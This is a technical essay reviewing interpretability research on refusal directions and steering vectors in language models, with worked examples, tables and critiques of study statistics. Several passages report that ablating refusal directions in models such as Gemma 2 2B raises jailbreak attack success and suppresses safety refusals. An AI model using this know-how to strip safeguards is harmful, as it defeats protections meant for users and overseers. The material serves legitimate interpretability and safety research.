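Cosine similarity is still useful for studying what later layers receive, because it is close to what the next layer receives after normalisation. The dot product is better for testing whether those layers write differently along r. Reporting the dot product together with the length of the stream in both runs would answer both questions, since readers could then compute the cosine similarity.

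Studies of activation addition have already used measures closer to the dot product. *GEMS* (2026), which presents a method for adding several steering vectors at once, subtracts the unsteered stream from the steered one at five layers after the intervention has ended. It then takes the dot product of the difference with each of three orthogonal directions, which it recomputes at each layer from the difference vectors for the three kinds of content being added. Unlike tracking one fixed r through every layer, this allows for a model representing the same content along different directions at different depths. The drawback is that the orthogonal directions depend on the order of the three vectors, because the method removes from each one whatever it shares with those before it.

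A trained probe can also replace r as the read-out. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steers one concept at a time and measures how the log-odds that a probe assigns to every other concept change. The steering features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features. Steering a concept changed its own log-odds as expected, but it also significantly affected concepts that should have been unrelated. The sizes of these cross-effects are not comparable with those in the refusal experiments, which used a different model output and intervention. The probe's advantage is that its weights are fitted to read the concept, whereas r comes from a search for a vector that changes behaviour.

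## Do several independent directions mean several mechanisms?

Wollschläger and colleagues ablated their representationally independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B, adding them one at a time. The attack success rate rose with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, though adding more than four raised it only slightly. They also ablated several difference-in-means directions from different layers, which worked no better than ablating one. They conclude that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal rather than different manifestations of a single mechanism.

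Several directions in the same model can pass the two tests that Arditi and colleagues applied to a single direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Ablating their direction stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones, so they called it "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". But if a model refuses whenever some total signal exceeds a threshold, removing any large contributor can stop a refusal, and adding enough of any contributor can cause one.

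Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether different directions affect different requests. They sampled several directions from the four-dimensional refusal cone of Gemma 2 2B and counted only the most effective one for each request. As a baseline, they ablated a single direction and sampled the same number of randomly varied answers. The cone did better with few samples, but random variation dominated with many. The cone's advantage with few samples suggests that the directions differ somewhat in which requests they affect.

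### One signal in several pieces

The combined ablation would give a similar curve if the directions carried parts of a single signal. Suppose one later unit adds the components along five orthogonal directions and writes the sum along a sixth. The log-odds of refusal are this sum minus 2. On a typical harmful request, the components are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and we ablate them in that order.

| Directions ablated | Log-odds of refusal | Share of requests answered |
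|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | −1.0 | 73% |
| 4 | −1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | −2.0 | 88% |

This invented network has only one refusal mechanism, but each successive ablation increases the share of requests answered by a smaller amount. The five directions also pass the dot-product test of representational independence, because no layer writes along any of them. All five can still change the expression of a sixth direction.

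The search may well have found directions that converge on a shared stage, since it optimised them all towards the same target responses. But the directions also had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction v, which limits what that stage could be. If it wrote along v, ablating any of its inputs would change the expression of v, and the loss would penalise the change. The stage would therefore have to write mostly in other directions, or lie in the last tenth of the layers, which the loss does not cover.

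The comparison with difference-in-means directions from several layers doesn't establish that representational independence causes the rising curve. Layers only add to the residual stream, so directions from nearby layers probably overlap heavily, and ablating several would then remove little more than ablating one. A better control would be a set of orthogonal refusal directions found without the independence loss. If ablating those together gave the same curve, representational independence would not be the cause.

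Wollschläger and colleagues describe the gains as additive and treat this as evidence for different mechanisms. In the invented network, the effects add exactly on the log-odds scale because all five directions contribute to one sum. We would therefore expect additivity from one simple shared mechanism as well as from several separate ones. The margin over the difference-in-means direction may also be unreliable. If this test used the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, like the study's main tests, a success rate near 80 per cent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

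The result is evidence against two kinds of redundancy. If each direction were a full backup for the others, ablating one would have almost no effect, but ablating the first independent direction alone gave a success rate of about 36 per cent. If the directions were near-copies, ablating more of them would not raise the success rate further, but it did.

### Why steering vectors are not unique

Many orthogonal vectors can have the same effect on a later computation. Let g be the gradient of some output, such as the log-odds that the model writes computer code, with respect to the stream at the layer where we steer. Adding a small vector u to the stream changes the output by about g·u, and adding any vector orthogonal to g to u leaves g·u unchanged. In d dimensions, the vectors with a given effect therefore form a hyperplane of d − 1 dimensions.

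Requiring the same effect on k outputs or prompts gives k equations of this kind. If any vector satisfies them all, the set of solutions has at least d − k dimensions. In a model with 2,048 dimensions, 100 requirements would leave at least 1,948. The behaviour we want therefore does not determine the steering vector unless we add another rule, such as choosing the shortest one.

Some of these solutions can be orthogonal to one another. In four dimensions, let g = (½, ½, ½, ½). Adding a vector of length 1 along g raises the output by 1, and so does adding a vector of length 2 along any of the four axes. More generally, n orthogonal vectors can all have the same effect if each is √n times as long as the shortest vector that produces it.

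A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048 dimensions, started with a vector that made the model answer in computer code when added at layer 8. A gradient search then looked for other vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, each orthogonal to the original and to all those already found. More than 800 of them made the model write code, though some of the later ones did so unreliably. They had norms of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, and those that the experimenter scaled down to 7 stopped working.

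A single linear read-out cannot explain this pattern. If each vector raised the same dot product by the same amount, their average would raise it by that amount too. But the average of the first 20 vectors did not make the model write code. Its length is only about 4.5, because averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. Multiplying the averages by √n restored their length and their effect.

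Some nonlinear computations would behave this way. Suppose a later stage responds to the squared length of the added vector within a large subspace. Each vector of length 20 in that subspace then produces a response of 400. The average of 20 such vectors, if they are orthogonal, produces a response of 20, and rescaling that average to length 20 brings the response back to 400. This is only one rule that fits, but under it every vector of length 20 in the subspace drives the same computation equally well.

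The search trained the vectors to produce similar activations at layer 16, so we should expect them to converge there. It is more surprising that there were so many. The number of orthogonal steering vectors may mostly reflect how many inputs can reach a computation, rather than how many computations there are.

The comparison with refusal is imperfect, because the code-writing vectors are long and may work only by producing activations that no text would produce. The refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found also affect refusal when ablated, so their effects are less likely to be artefacts of very large interventions. These directions could still all feed into the same refusal stage.

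### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of eleven categories of prompts. Some categories contained harmful requests, while others contained requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. One category contained harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

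In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranged from −0.06 (incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous) to 0.92 (hate speech and crime). Directions computed from different samples of the same category had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling error cannot explain most of the differences between categories.

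Steering along these directions had much more uniform effects. Joad and colleagues tested each one on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At a dose of 100 in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 per cent of each group. They conclude that the directions all act as a single control knob, which raises refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together.

At that dose the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects can't differ much. At a dose of 30, the over-refusal rate ranged from 38 to 82 per cent. Some of this variation may arise because some directions have to move the stream further than others to produce the same effect, so comparing them at equal over-refusal is fairer. The crime direction reached 66 per cent over-refusal at a dose of 30, where the model refused 98 per cent of harmful prompts. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person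 reached the same over-refusal rate at a dose of 60, where the model refused all the harmful prompts.

This is consistent with one shared trade-off, but the test could hardly have revealed a different one, because even at a dose of 10 every direction gave a refusal rate of at least 89 per cent on harmful prompts. The direction for incomplete requests in another model, Qwen-7B-Chat, was an exception. Steering along it left both refusal rates near 50 per cent, where the experiment was designed to start them.

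Even identical trade-offs would not show that the directions share a mechanism. Two separate routes to refusal could produce the same trade-off curve if both were easier to trigger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

The directions had similar effects on the number of refusals but differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In Gemma, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made all the refusals cite the model's own limitations. The general safety direction made them all cite harm or ethics, and the direction for incomplete requests made 76 per cent of them treat the request as unclear. The effects were less distinct in Llama 3 8B, where steering along the first direction most often produced refusals that cited safety.

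To explain the similar refusal rates, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across the eleven categories. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all eleven lists. This is inconsistent with their pairwise counts, because features shared by all eleven lists cannot outnumber those shared by any two, and the smallest pairwise overlap is 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer.

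That would still be a large overlap, but long lists may exaggerate it. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* uses the same kind of sparse autoencoder on Gemma and reports an average of about 91 active features at layer 20. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones. Joad and colleagues steered with only ten features per category, so the overlap among those would be more informative.

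Ablation results are less uniform than steering results. Adding a direction tests whether later layers respond to it, while ablating it tests whether the model was relying on it. In Gemma, ablating any one of the eleven directions reversed at most 14.1 per cent of 227 refusals, and ablating the general safety direction reversed only 1.8 per cent. But ablating another direction, computed from different prompts in the same safety dataset, reversed 75.8 per cent. Because the result depends so much on how the direction was estimated, the low figures are poor evidence that the model has many refusal mechanisms.

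In a separate test on Gemma, ablating a safety direction reduced some kinds of refusal more than others. Across the safety categories, the model still refused 0 to 15 per cent of the prompts it had originally refused. It still refused 34 to 45 per cent in four other categories: incomplete requests, unanswerable requests, unsupported requests, and requests that treat the model as a person. Joad and colleagues infer that refusals in these four categories rely on additional components. A single mechanism could also produce the difference if those refusals started further above its threshold.

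### Selective effects on two kinds of refusal

A double dissociation would be stronger evidence. One intervention would weaken behaviour A but leave B intact, and another would do the reverse. If both interventions weakened the same signal, this pattern could not arise merely because one behaviour starts closer to the threshold.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports a double dissociation in Gemma 2 9B, using its directions for harmful requests and for questions about the model. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.252. The ablation removed the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely associated with each direction at layer 20, rather than the directions themselves.

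| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features had no effect on refusals. Each category had at most 20 prompts, so the fall from 100 to 95 per cent was a single prompt.

The result also depends on how one measures refusal. The percentages come from a classifier that looks for characteristic phrases, but the study also had a language model rate each answer's compliance from 0 to 5. On this scale, only one half of the double dissociation is clear. Removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the other features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20, and that interval included zero.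 In those answers, the model had mostly replaced explicit refusals with deflections.

The study used activation addition to apply the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model responded to questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 per cent of the questions, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens at the largest dose. Random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI" in responses to harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. So a direction that selectively affects whether the model refuses one kind of request can also change how it words its refusals of another.

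The study considers whether its selective effects come from two refusal circuits or from two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage. To compare these explanations, it repeated the ablation at layers 9, 20 and 31, choosing the features afresh at each layer. Removing the harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 but a clear effect at layers 20 and 31. Removing the other features had small effects at all three layers. The study takes these different patterns across layers as evidence for two circuits.

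A shared refusal stage explains the results at least as well. The two detectors could operate at different depths, which would give them different profiles, and then feed the same later layers. At layer 31, removing the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65. Many of the features selected there concern apologies and warnings, which both kinds of refusal could use. We would expect this off-target effect after two detectors had fed a common stage.

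### Directions, effects and circuits

The claim that a model has separate refusal directions needs the least evidence. The vectors must differ from each other more than repeated estimates of the same direction do, and each must affect refusal more than random vectors of the same size. They do not have to be orthogonal. Joad and colleagues' data meet the first requirement well, because cosine similarities are low between categories and at least 0.95 within a category.

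To show that two directions have separate effects, an experimenter must measure how each intervention changes at least two outputs. These could be refusals of two kinds of request, or the decision to refuse and the wording of the refusal. The interventions should be comparable in strength and small enough to keep the outputs from getting close to their minimum or maximum. The combined ablation in Gemma 2 2B measured a single refusal rate, so it shows that ablating more directions has a larger effect, but it cannot show that the directions do different things.

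Evidence for separate circuits has to come from the components between the directions and the output. Suppose holding one set of later attention heads and MLPs at their normal values blocks the effect of ablating r but not of ablating v, while holding another set does the reverse. The two effects then depend on different components. If holding a single set blocks both effects, they share at least one stage. Neither Wollschläger and colleagues' combined ablation nor the study of two kinds of refusal held later components fixed in this way, so both results are compatible with the directions being separate inputs to one refusal stage.

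Any two refusal circuits must eventually converge, because the same final layer produces the words of every answer. Anyone who claims that two circuits are separate therefore needs to specify the layer up to which they stay separate.

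## How do you test whether two interventions act separately?

To test whether r and v act separately, we have to steer along each one alone and along both at once, using the same prompts, and compare the combined effect with what the separate effects predict. Steering along each one alone shows only what that direction does, so we need the combined run to see whether they interact.

### Building the test

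The experimenter first fixes the two vectors, the layer, the token positions, the prompts, the doses and the output to measure. Two vectors can act separately at one layer or dose and interact at another, so an experimenter who chooses these settings after seeing the results can pick ones that support either conclusion. It also helps to decide in advance how large an interaction would matter.

Next, we apply each direction alone and measure its effect on both its own target and the other direction's target. For a refusal direction and a language direction, these could be the log-odds of a refusal and the log-odds of an answer in French. If we measured only the direction's own target, we could miss a side effect. Erramilli shows this in the small transformer trained on two hidden random processes, where the aim was to control the model's estimate of one process without changing its estimate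 of the other. A deliberately mixed intervention cut the squared error in the target from 25.02 to 4.81, not far from the 3.56 from a clean intervention, but movement in the other estimate rose from 0.037 to 0.079.

A direction that detects its target well may still fail to control it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a difference-in-means direction in Gemma 2 2B that perfectly separated questions about invented entities from questions about real ones. Adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of what they wanted. If a direction has no effect on its own target at the chosen dose, its lack of effect on the other target is very little evidence that the two interventions act separately.

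The basic test runs every prompt four times: with neither intervention, with the first only, with the second only, and with both. Using the same prompts each time cancels out differences between prompts.

We then repeat the runs with random directions of the same length, because a large enough vector disturbs the model whichever way it points. In Shi's study of moral framing, the measured output is the log-odds of answering "acceptable" rather than "unacceptable". At a dose of 40, the framing direction changed it by 1.72 on average, ignoring sign, and two random vectors changed it by 0.78 and 0.64. Two vectors are too few to show how much random effects vary. To check a direction that stops Gemma from wrapping its JSON output in code-block markers, Galeone and colleagues used 100 random directions and 10 built from pairs of irrelevant tokens. The chosen direction removed the markers from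 every answer, and none of the 110 others had any effect.

A test of interaction needs random pairs as well as random single directions. Two large random vectors can interact simply because the first has pushed the model to a point where it responds differently to any further change. Pairing r with random vectors also shows whether r interacts with v in particular or with any vector.

Finally, the result has to hold on prompts that weren't used to find the directions or choose the doses. These should differ from the original prompts in more than their subject. Shi's classifier for framing was perfect on an ordinary test set, which used the same question templates as the training data, but scored only 59 per cent on 32 questions with new wording, where a simple keyword search scored 75 per cent. An independence result obtained only on the familiar templates could also fail on new wording.

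### The interaction contrast

With Y for the output in each of the four runs, the interaction contrast is

contrast = Y(both) − Y(first) − Y(second) + Y(neither)

The effect of the second intervention is Y(both) − Y(first) when the first is on, and Y(second) − Y(neither) when the first is off. The contrast is the difference between these two effects, so it is zero when the second intervention has the same effect whether the first is on or off. Swapping the labels "first" and "second" does not change the contrast. For small doses, the second-derivative rule approximates it.

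Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because the contrast combines the noise of four averages instead of two. If the four conditions used separate samples, we would need twice as many prompts per condition to measure the contrast as precisely as a single effect, and eight times as many to detect an interaction half as large with the same confidence. Running all four conditions on the same prompts usually reduces these numbers, because we can compute the contrast for each prompt and then average.

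The contrasts for individual prompts are also worth reporting. If two directions reinforce each other on half the prompts and cancel on the other half, the average contrast can be zero even though they interact on every prompt.

### The contrast depends on the scale

Suppose the logit (the log-odds) of a refusal starts at −1, and each of two interventions adds 2. The logit is −1 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The contrast is 3 − 1 − 1 + (−1) = 0, so the effects add exactly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, and their contrast is about −0.24. The interventions are therefore functionally independent when measured in logits, but interfere with each other when measured in probability.

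The sign of the contrast in probability depends on the starting point, even though the two effects in logits stay the same:

| Starting logit | Probability with neither | With either one | With both | Contrast in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | −0.24 |

In the last row, the effects cannot add in probability, because each one alone raises the probability by 0.46 and together they would bring it to 1.19.

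Contrasts are most misleading when behaviour has a sharp threshold. Galeone and colleagues report that Gemma always used the code-block markers when the dose was below 2.5 and never used them when it was above 3.5. Two doses of 2 along the same direction therefore have no effect separately, but together they remove every marker. The share of answers with markers is 0 with both doses and 1 in the other three runs, which gives a contrast of −1, a strong interaction between a direction and itself.

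In Shi's study, whether an effect looks selective depends on whether it is measured in accuracy or log-odds. The test set includes ten pairs of questions about the same scenario, where the correct answer depends on whether the question is framed around a rule or around consequences. Adding the framing direction raised accuracy on the ten rule-framed questions from 40 to 70 per cent and changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed questions. Shi takes this as a sign that the direction acts specifically on rule-framed questions. But the log-odds moved by a similar amount in both groups. The model had already answered eight of the ten consequence-framed questions correctly, and Shi also mentions that a ceiling effect would explain the pattern.

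Logits are a sensible default scale for a model's choice between two answers, since the last layer computes them as a weighted sum before converting them into probabilities. But they aren't the only reasonable scale, and some interactions that appear in logits would vanish on another. If v raises the output when r is off and lowers it when r is on, however, this reversal will appear as an interaction on every scale that keeps the outputs in the same order.

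### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Other tests check whether changing one fact that a model recalls also changes others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of facts about five kinds of entity, including the country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude of 3,552 cities. The aim is to find a part of the activation that controls one attribute of a city without affecting the rest.

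Instead of adding or removing a direction, these tests swap values between two inputs. Let x be the stream at the last token of "Paris" in one prompt, and let x* be the stream at the last token of "Tokyo" in another. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are k orthogonal unit vectors. The swap is

x′ = x + QQᵀ(x* − x)

This replaces the components of x along those k vectors with those of x* and leaves all the orthogonal components unchanged. With k = 1 it resembles directional ablation, except that it sets the component to its value on another real input instead of zero, so that input determines the strength of the intervention.

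If the k vectors encode the city's continent, a prompt about the continent of Paris should now produce "Asia", while a prompt about its language should still produce "French". The cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. Huang and colleagues average the two to get a disentanglement score.

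Distributed alignment search can find the vectors. It performs the swap on many pairs of inputs and adjusts the k vectors by gradient descent until the model gives the other input's answer. The plain method trains only for the cause score, so Huang and colleagues also tried a multi-task version that penalises changes to the other attributes. The table gives disentanglement scores for Llama 2 7B, in per cent, at each method's best layer.

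| What the swap replaces | New entities | New prompt templates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace from the multi-task version | 60.1 | 65.6 |

On prompts that the model answers correctly, a swap that changed nothing would have an isolation score near 100 and a cause score near 0, for an average of about 50. A result in the high forties is therefore no better than changing nothing, and the two scores are more informative than their average.

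In the plain version, swapping the continent also changed the timezone 62 per cent of the time. The multi-task version greatly reduced most such effects, so the subspaces from the plain method had contained unnecessary information. But no supervised method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Changing a city's country may change its language because the model stores the two together, or because a later layer computes the language from the country, and the isolation score would be low in either case. Latitude and longitude don't determine each other, so a shared representation seems more likely for them.

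The result also depends on the layer. The isolation score for the country subspace rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the same pair of attributes can look entangled early in the network and fairly separate later. To isolate each attribute, the multi-task method needed about 4 per cent of the activation's dimensions, or roughly 160 of Llama's 4,096, rather than a single direction.

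Averaging the isolation score over attributes can hide a serious failure. A city has five attributes besides the target, so a swap that always changed one and never changed the other four would still score 0.8. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, use a stricter definition. They hold one factor in the data fixed, force the others to different values, and measure how much a given part of the representation changes in the worst case. They also point out that a representation of an image's content may ignore its style while the representation of style still depends on content. Experimenters should test for influence in both directions.

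### Newer results on isolating variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) tests distributed alignment search on variables in a computation instead of facts about cities. The hypothesis is that a model answering a multiple-choice question first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. To distinguish position from letter, the test swaps in part of the activations from another question with a different correct position and different letters. If the swapped part carries only the position, the model should give the original question's letter at the new position. If it carries the letter, the model should give the other question's correct letter.

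On grade-school science questions in Gemma 2 2B, swapping the position variable using distributed alignment search gave the predicted answer 88 per cent of the time at the best layer. Choosing among individual entries of the activation gave 80 per cent, and choosing among sparse-autoencoder features gave 70. Averaged over layers, the figures were 76, 63 and 54. Mueller and colleagues conclude that distributed alignment search is the best of the methods they tried and that the autoencoder features are no better than the raw entries.

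The methods did much worse at isolating whether a two-digit addition carries a one. The best of these three reached 44 per cent in Gemma and 65 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. The models may add numbers without a separate variable for the carry, leaving nothing to isolate, so the low scores do not show that carrying is entangled with something else.

Sparse autoencoders may be improving at the task. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts the city test for them by training a mask to select which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. On this kind of test, *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports a cause score of 0.6 for its autoencoder, about double that of others with similar sparsity. Its isolation score was 0.65, which means that attributes that should have stayed the same changed about a third of the time.

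All these tests change one thing at a time. A subspace for country and a subspace for continent could each score perfectly and still produce something unexpected when an experimenter swaps both, because none of the tests covers that case.

### A factorial dataset and a test of order

Shi's October 2026 study comes closer to testing two directions together. Shi crossed the two properties the directions track, a question's framing and the right judgment, in scenarios from the existing collections ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101. Shi trained the two classifiers on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

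In Qwen 2.5 7B, the dot product with the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with framing and 0.03 with judgment. The dot product with the judgment direction correlated at 0.86 with judgment and 0.02 with framing. Results were similar in Llama and Mistral models. This is good evidence that the models represent the two properties differently, at least on questions written from these templates.

The design crosses properties of the questions rather than interventions on the model, so the result is not yet evidence that the directions act separately. Steering along either direction also changes the same output, the log-odds of "acceptable". The study has no separate measure of framing, so it cannot show that the framing direction changes framing without changing judgment.

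The steering results contain a sign of dependence. Among questions with a permissive answer, the judgment direction at a dose of 60 raised the log-odds by 1.11 on rule-framed questions but lowered them by 0.41 on consequence-framed ones. The difference is 1.52, with a standard error of about 0.23 if we treat the two groups of 60 questions as independent samples. Because the effect changes sign, no change of scale would remove the difference. If the model represents framing along the framing direction, an interaction between the two directions would produce this pattern. But the two groups also differ in wording and partly in source, so something other than framing could be responsible.

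Shi's argument for functional independence rests on the order test described in the first section, where the trained pair was at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs. The trained pair's mean difference on the 30 test questions was 0.719, compared with 0.915 for the random pairs (standard deviation 0.134).

That puts the trained pair 1.46 standard deviations below the average ((0.719 − 0.915)/0.134 = −1.46), which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.07 under a normal distribution. Like the percentile, this is weak evidence, yet Shi reports t = −4.20 and p < 0.0001.

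Shi calls this a permutation test, but a permutation test against 100 random pairs cannot give a p-value below about 0.01, because the most extreme possible result is first among 101. Shi does not explain how t was computed. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 100 gives t = −14.6, and dividing it by the square root of 30 gives t = −8.0, so neither reproduces the reported figure. Comparing the trained pair's 30 separate values with the fixed number 0.915 could reproduce it, but that would test whether this pair differs from the average random pair, as many random pairs also would. The percentile measures how unusual the pair is among random pairs.

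Even a convincing p-value would not show independence, because swapping the order also changes the layer at which each direction acts. Let E₅(A) be the effect of adding direction A at layer 5, and so on. If the two directions never interact, then

result of A then B − result of B then A = [E₅(A) − E₁₀(A)] − [E₅(B) − E₁₀(B)]

The right side is zero only if moving from layer 5 to layer 10 changes both effects by the same amount. The order test therefore responds to how much each direction's effect depends on the layer. In Shi's experiments, this dependence was large. For rule-framed questions with a permissive answer, a dose of 60 along the framing direction changed the log-odds by +0.92 at layer 6 and by −3.00 at layer 9. At layer 10, the same series of runs gives −1.08, but the main results give +2.03 for the same kind of question and dose. Shi does not explain the discrepancy.

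A direct test would add both directions at one layer and compute the contrast for each question.

### Why single interventions can miss an interaction

Erramilli's preprint of August 2026, *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats the problem as one of measurement design. Each experiment changes several components or directions at once by chosen amounts a₁, a₂ and so on, and the model of the response is

response = sum of aᵢxᵢ + sum over pairs of aᵢaⱼΓᵢⱼ + error

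Here xᵢ is the effect of direction i alone, and Γᵢⱼ is the interaction between i and j. If only one of the amounts is nonzero, every product aᵢaⱼ is zero, so the interaction terms are zero.

Single interventions can miss an interaction, as they do in the product network when both components start at zero. The proof compares that network with one whose output is always 0. Changing either component alone gives 0 in both networks, however large the change, and the gradients at the starting point are also 0. No number of these measurements can distinguish the two networks, but a single run that changes both components can.

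Testing every pair separately soon requires many measurements, since 64 directions form 2,016 pairs. If only a few pairs interact, changing many directions at once in varied combinations and fitting the equation takes fewer measurements. Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 components, two separate effects and two interactions. Between 64 and 72 combined measurements were enough to find both interacting pairs and predict new combinations well. Every method without pair terms had an R² below 0.5, even with 256 measurements.

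This saving depends on having few interactions and varied combinations. If two directions always change together in the fitting data, either could be causing an effect. Erramilli therefore checks each fitted equation on new combinations in which the two directions change separately.

Whether we find an interaction in a given computation also depends on which directions we choose. Erramilli used a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so the meaning of each direction is known. The program detects an A followed by a B. If one of the directions represents the answer, "A then B", a sum of separate effects predicts the output perfectly. If the only directions are "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B", the sum explains about half the variance, and adding their product makes the prediction perfect again.

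### A pair of head groups that needed an interaction term

Erramilli next applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small. Besides the three name movers and eight backup heads, the circuit for this task has two negative name movers, which lower the score of a name that earlier heads have already copied. The output is the margin between the right name's logit and the wrong one's. The table shows how this margin changed when Erramilli replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, over eight forms of the sentence.

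| Heads ablated | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Name movers | −0.30 |
| Negative name movers | +2.27 |
| Both groups | +0.14 |

If the separate effects simply added, removing both groups would raise the margin by 1.97. It rose by only 0.14, so the contrast is −1.83 (95 per cent interval −2.08 to −1.57). Erramilli's explanation is that the negative heads act on what the name movers write, so removing the negative heads releases a large signal when the name movers are working but little when they are gone.

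This contrast was larger than the better-known one between the name movers and their backups, which had a magnitude of 1.08. It was still the larger of the two when Erramilli replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages.

Comparing whole groups does not show whether the interaction matters for ordinary combinations of heads, so Erramilli also ablated 239 different subsets of the heads and tried to predict the result for subsets left out of the fit. A model that added up the effects of the three groups had an R² of 0.752. Adding an interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised it to 0.887, while an interaction between name movers and backups raised it only to 0.774. Losing the backups matters most when the whole primary route is gone, and few subsets remove nearly all of that route.

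Replacing the groups' outputs with their averages left a three-way interaction of 0.32 beyond the pairwise ones, and replacing them with zeros left 0.60. The interaction between two of the groups therefore depends on whether the third is intact. Steering directions could behave the same way, so two of them might pass a pairwise test but fail it once someone steers along a third.

### A case where addition was enough

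In a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, Erramilli took eight directions, each the difference between harmful and benign prompts at a different layer from 5 to 26. To measure the output, Erramilli compared the log-probabilities of four openings typical of a refusal with those of four typical of compliance. Erramilli fitted two equations to the effects of combined interventions at two doses, then tested the equations at a dose in between, on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

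| | Separate effects only | With all 28 pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | 20 | 48 |
| R² on new data | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Average error on new data | 0.00379 | 0.00380 |

Adding the pairs made the average error 0.3 per cent worse, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.6 per cent worse to 5.7 per cent better. Erramilli had decided beforehand that an improvement of 5 per cent would matter. The result gives no reason to use the larger equation, but it does not rule out a useful gain, because the interval just includes 5 per cent. Erramilli rightly calls it a decision to stop rather than a proof that the two equations are equivalent.

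The interventions also seem to have been weak. An R² of 0.983 with a root-mean-square error of 0.0047 implies the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.036. If these are log-odds, a typical intervention would have changed a 50% chance of refusal by about one percentage point. Interactions shrink with the product of the two interventions' strengths, so an experiment with interventions this weak could easily miss an interaction that matters at ordinary steering strengths.

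The eight directions also all come from the same contrast between harmful and benign prompts. The experiment shows that small pushes towards refusal at different layers add up, but it does not test whether different refusal directions at the same layer act separately. Testing this for the orthogonal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found would require the four runs at doses strong enough to change some of the model's answers.

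## When does a causal test of independence give the wrong answer?

The four-run test can give the wrong answer in two ways. An intervention may work through a path that the network doesn't use on ordinary text, which makes a direction look like part of a mechanism when it isn't. The test may also be too weak to detect an interaction that exists.

### An effect that the intervention creates

Swapping a component between two inputs, as the tests on cities did, also goes by the name of subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it can go wrong, using a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

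hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit) = x

The output ignores the first unit. The second unit could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries x.

Suppose the input is 1, and we swap in values from a run where it was 5. Swapping the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Swapping the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. If we instead swap along the unit vector a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between those two units, the output changes. The component along a is 1/√2 in one run and 5/√2 in the other, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as for an input of 5.

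The swap adds half of the first unit's difference between the runs to the second unit. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

Directional ablation also uses the same vector to read and write, so it can create the same kind of effect. Let b = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which is orthogonal to a, and suppose we ablate a and b, each with an input of 1.

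| Ablated | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| a | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| b | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2 |
| Both | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

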